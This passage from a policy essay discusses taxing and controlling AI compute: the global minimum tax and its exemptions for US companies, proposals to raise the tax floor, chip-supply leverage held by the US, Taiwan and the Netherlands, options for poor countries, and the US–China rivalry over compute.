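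The global minimum tax is weaker evidence about compute, because the largest owners are now partly exempt. The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026) reports that President Trump threatened to leave the agreement and Republicans in Congress threatened a "revenge tax" on foreign companies. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted a compromise. Bermuda can still collect the missing tax on an American company's profits there, but if it chooses not to, the two backup rules no longer apply to groups with American headquarters, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. All five hyperscalers are American. The US has its own minimum tax on their foreign earnings, which fills part of the gap. The OECD has promised to review the arrangement by 2029, according to RegFollower.

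The minimum tax also leaves countries fairly free to compete for data centers. It exempts a return on buildings and equipment that will eventually be 5% of their value. If a country charged no income tax, the owner of the $100 installation that makes $20 after depreciation would owe the 15% on only $15, or $2.25. Exemptions from sales and property taxes don't count against the minimum, because the rules cover only taxes on income. The January agreement further protected tax incentives linked to real spending or production. So a country can no longer gain much by attracting paper profits from companies that remain fully covered, but it can still offer subsidies to attract the chips.

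### Raising the floor

The Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share the gains from AI, proposes building on these rules by raising the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%. It roughly estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. Countries would set their own lower rates for smaller companies.

It would also revive a stalled part of the OECD plan that lets countries tax companies according to where their customers are. Suppose a company has $100 billion of sales and $40 billion of profit. The plan takes the profit above 10% of sales, here $30 billion, and divides a quarter of it, $7.5 billion, among countries. A country with 1% of the company's sales could tax $75 million of profit and, at a 20% rate, collect $15 million. The Windfall Trust suggests gradually raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, at which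 point the country would collect $30 million.

The proposal has the advantage of using an existing agreement. But it would collect nothing from a developer that makes no profit, however much compute the developer controls. The Windfall Trust also concedes that any expert who has worked on the OECD negotiations will be deeply skeptical, and hopes that a crisis will change what governments consider possible.

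Smaller groups of countries could start sooner. The Windfall Trust cites an EU Tax Observatory estimate that moving to a 21% rate could increase the European Union's annual minimum-tax revenue from about €80 billion to nearly €170 billion. Losing the right to top up taxes on American companies would reduce both figures.

### Who controls the supply of chips

Compute is unusually easy for a small group of countries to control. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip at its plants in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands, and chips designed by Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

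Most of the chips then go to the US. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the US had acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. That 10% is still about twice Chinese companies' share in Epoch AI's ownership data, partly because the two estimates use different sources.

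The table compares these shares with Epoch AI's older count of large clusters (*AI supercomputers performance share by country*) and a projection from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

| | Large clusters, May 2025 | Compute acquired since 2022 | Projection for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | 72% | About 69% |
| China | 15% | About 10% | 15% |
| Everyone else | About 10% | About 18% | 16%, including 5% in Europe |

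US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicts a higher American share, about 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026).

Suppose the US, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to sell advanced chips only to countries that taxed compute at some minimum rate. A haven that refused would keep its existing chips. But if it started with 5% of the world's compute, and the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 0.8% after two years. Rapid growth lets owners move their investment quickly, but it also makes every haven dependent on continued deliveries of new chips.

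This is a strong reply to Trammell and Patel's fear that a haven could grow too large for other countries to punish, as long as few countries can make advanced chips. Once robots could build a chip factory anywhere, the threat would stop working, so a coalition would have to set its terms before then. The US and the Netherlands already restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Using such restrictions to enforce taxes would give more countries a reason to develop their own chips.

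The US could do a lot without a coalition. American companies own most of the world's compute, and American law can apply to their operations abroad. A ceiling on a company's compute could include its chips in every country, which would remove the advantage of building in Abu Dhabi. A company that moved its headquarters to escape the ceiling would still want American customers, and Congress could apply the ceiling to any company that served them. Britain or Kenya could not credibly make the same threat, because a hyperscaler could afford to lose either market.

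The main obstacle is therefore that the US may not want to act. In the minimum tax negotiations, it used its economic weight to win exemptions for its own companies.

### Countries with little compute

If AI can do the work, poor countries can no longer catch up with rich ones by equipping their workers better. Suppose an American bank closes a call center in Manila and replaces it with AI running in Ohio. The Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, and a US fund that pays dividends to American citizens gives nothing to the people who lost their jobs.

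Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf because of its energy. But natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, so even owning all of them would not make the poorest countries rich soon. Foreigners also own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's, according to Trammell and Patel. They think redistribution between countries would be even more valuable under full automation than it is today, but also even more utopian.

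The most ambitious plan is the Global Justice Report by Thomas Piketty, Gabriel Zucman and colleagues, which proposes worldwide taxes on wealth and income to pay for an income guarantee in every country. Murphy (2026), in *Debate Ammunition*, calls it fantasy, because it assumes away tax havens and the difficulty of finding and valuing wealth. The supply of chips offers a partial answer, but only for compute, which is easier to find than a painting or a secret bank account.

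Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, where poor countries have more influence than at the OECD. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) says the convention could be the biggest change ever to global tax rules. RegFollower reports that critics of the January compromise say it has shifted momentum from the OECD to these talks. But the US, which hosts most of the world's compute, walked out of the talks in February 2025, so a convention might not bind it.

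A poor country can act alone by taxing what its residents buy. If its consumers spend $1 billion a year on AI services, a 15% consumption tax raises $150 million, ten times what the country would get from the OECD's plan for residual profits in the earlier example. But its own residents would probably pay most of the tax through higher prices, whereas a tax on residual profits takes more from the owners. Taxes aimed at foreign technology companies also invite retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

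The rent on compute is not yet large enough to give countries much to share. At 94 cents an hour for 7,000 hours of use a year, the rent on 20 million H100-equivalents is about $130 billion a year, or roughly $16 for each person in the world. An agreement to share it would matter far more after AI had replaced most workers, but countries whose workers had lost their bargaining power would then have less to offer in return.

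### Rival states

A tax that slowed the growth of American compute might also strengthen China, whose leaders don't face competitive elections. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have limited time to pull ahead. It describes the American lead as fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States while China mobilizes to catch up. It calls for democracies to build more compute together.

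The larger the American lead, the less this counts against restraint. The US has acquired about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. If restraint cut American growth from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year while China's compute grew 2.5-fold, China would need almost nine years to catch up. If China's compute quadrupled every year instead, it would need less than three years. Such fast growth looks unlikely soon, given the export controls. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

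Many remedies wouldn't reduce a country's total compute. If Google had to sell 3 million chips to other American companies, the US would have as much compute as before. Limits on founders' votes, or rules about which orders an AI may obey, wouldn't reduce it either. The rivalry objection is strongest against heavy taxes on new data centers and levies that deter investors.

Defenders of restraint reply that concentrated power at home carries the same danger. A democracy has reason to want its own side to lead only if that side stays accountable. If a president could replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI, or a few owners could ignore the government, winning the race would give control of the most powerful AI to people voters couldn't remove. Fear of a rival can also make such concentration more likely, because it gives a government a reason to protect its largest AI companies and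 exempt them from ordinary limits.

I think this reply answers anyone who treats rivalry as a reason to reject every limit, but it doesn't show that the two dangers are equally likely. American owners still face courts, elections and rival owners, while Chinese voters have no comparable way to remove their leaders. If the United States alone made a large cut in its compute, it would be betting that those protections matter less than they seem to.

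The risk would be smaller if China accepted the same limits. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China have acquired about 82% of the compute added since 2022, so an agreement between them would cover most of the world's supply. Each could use satellite images to check part of the other's compliance. Epoch AI, a private research group, has used such images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. But satellite images can't show who controls the chips inside a building, so a treaty limiting each owner's share would also need inspectors with access to company records.
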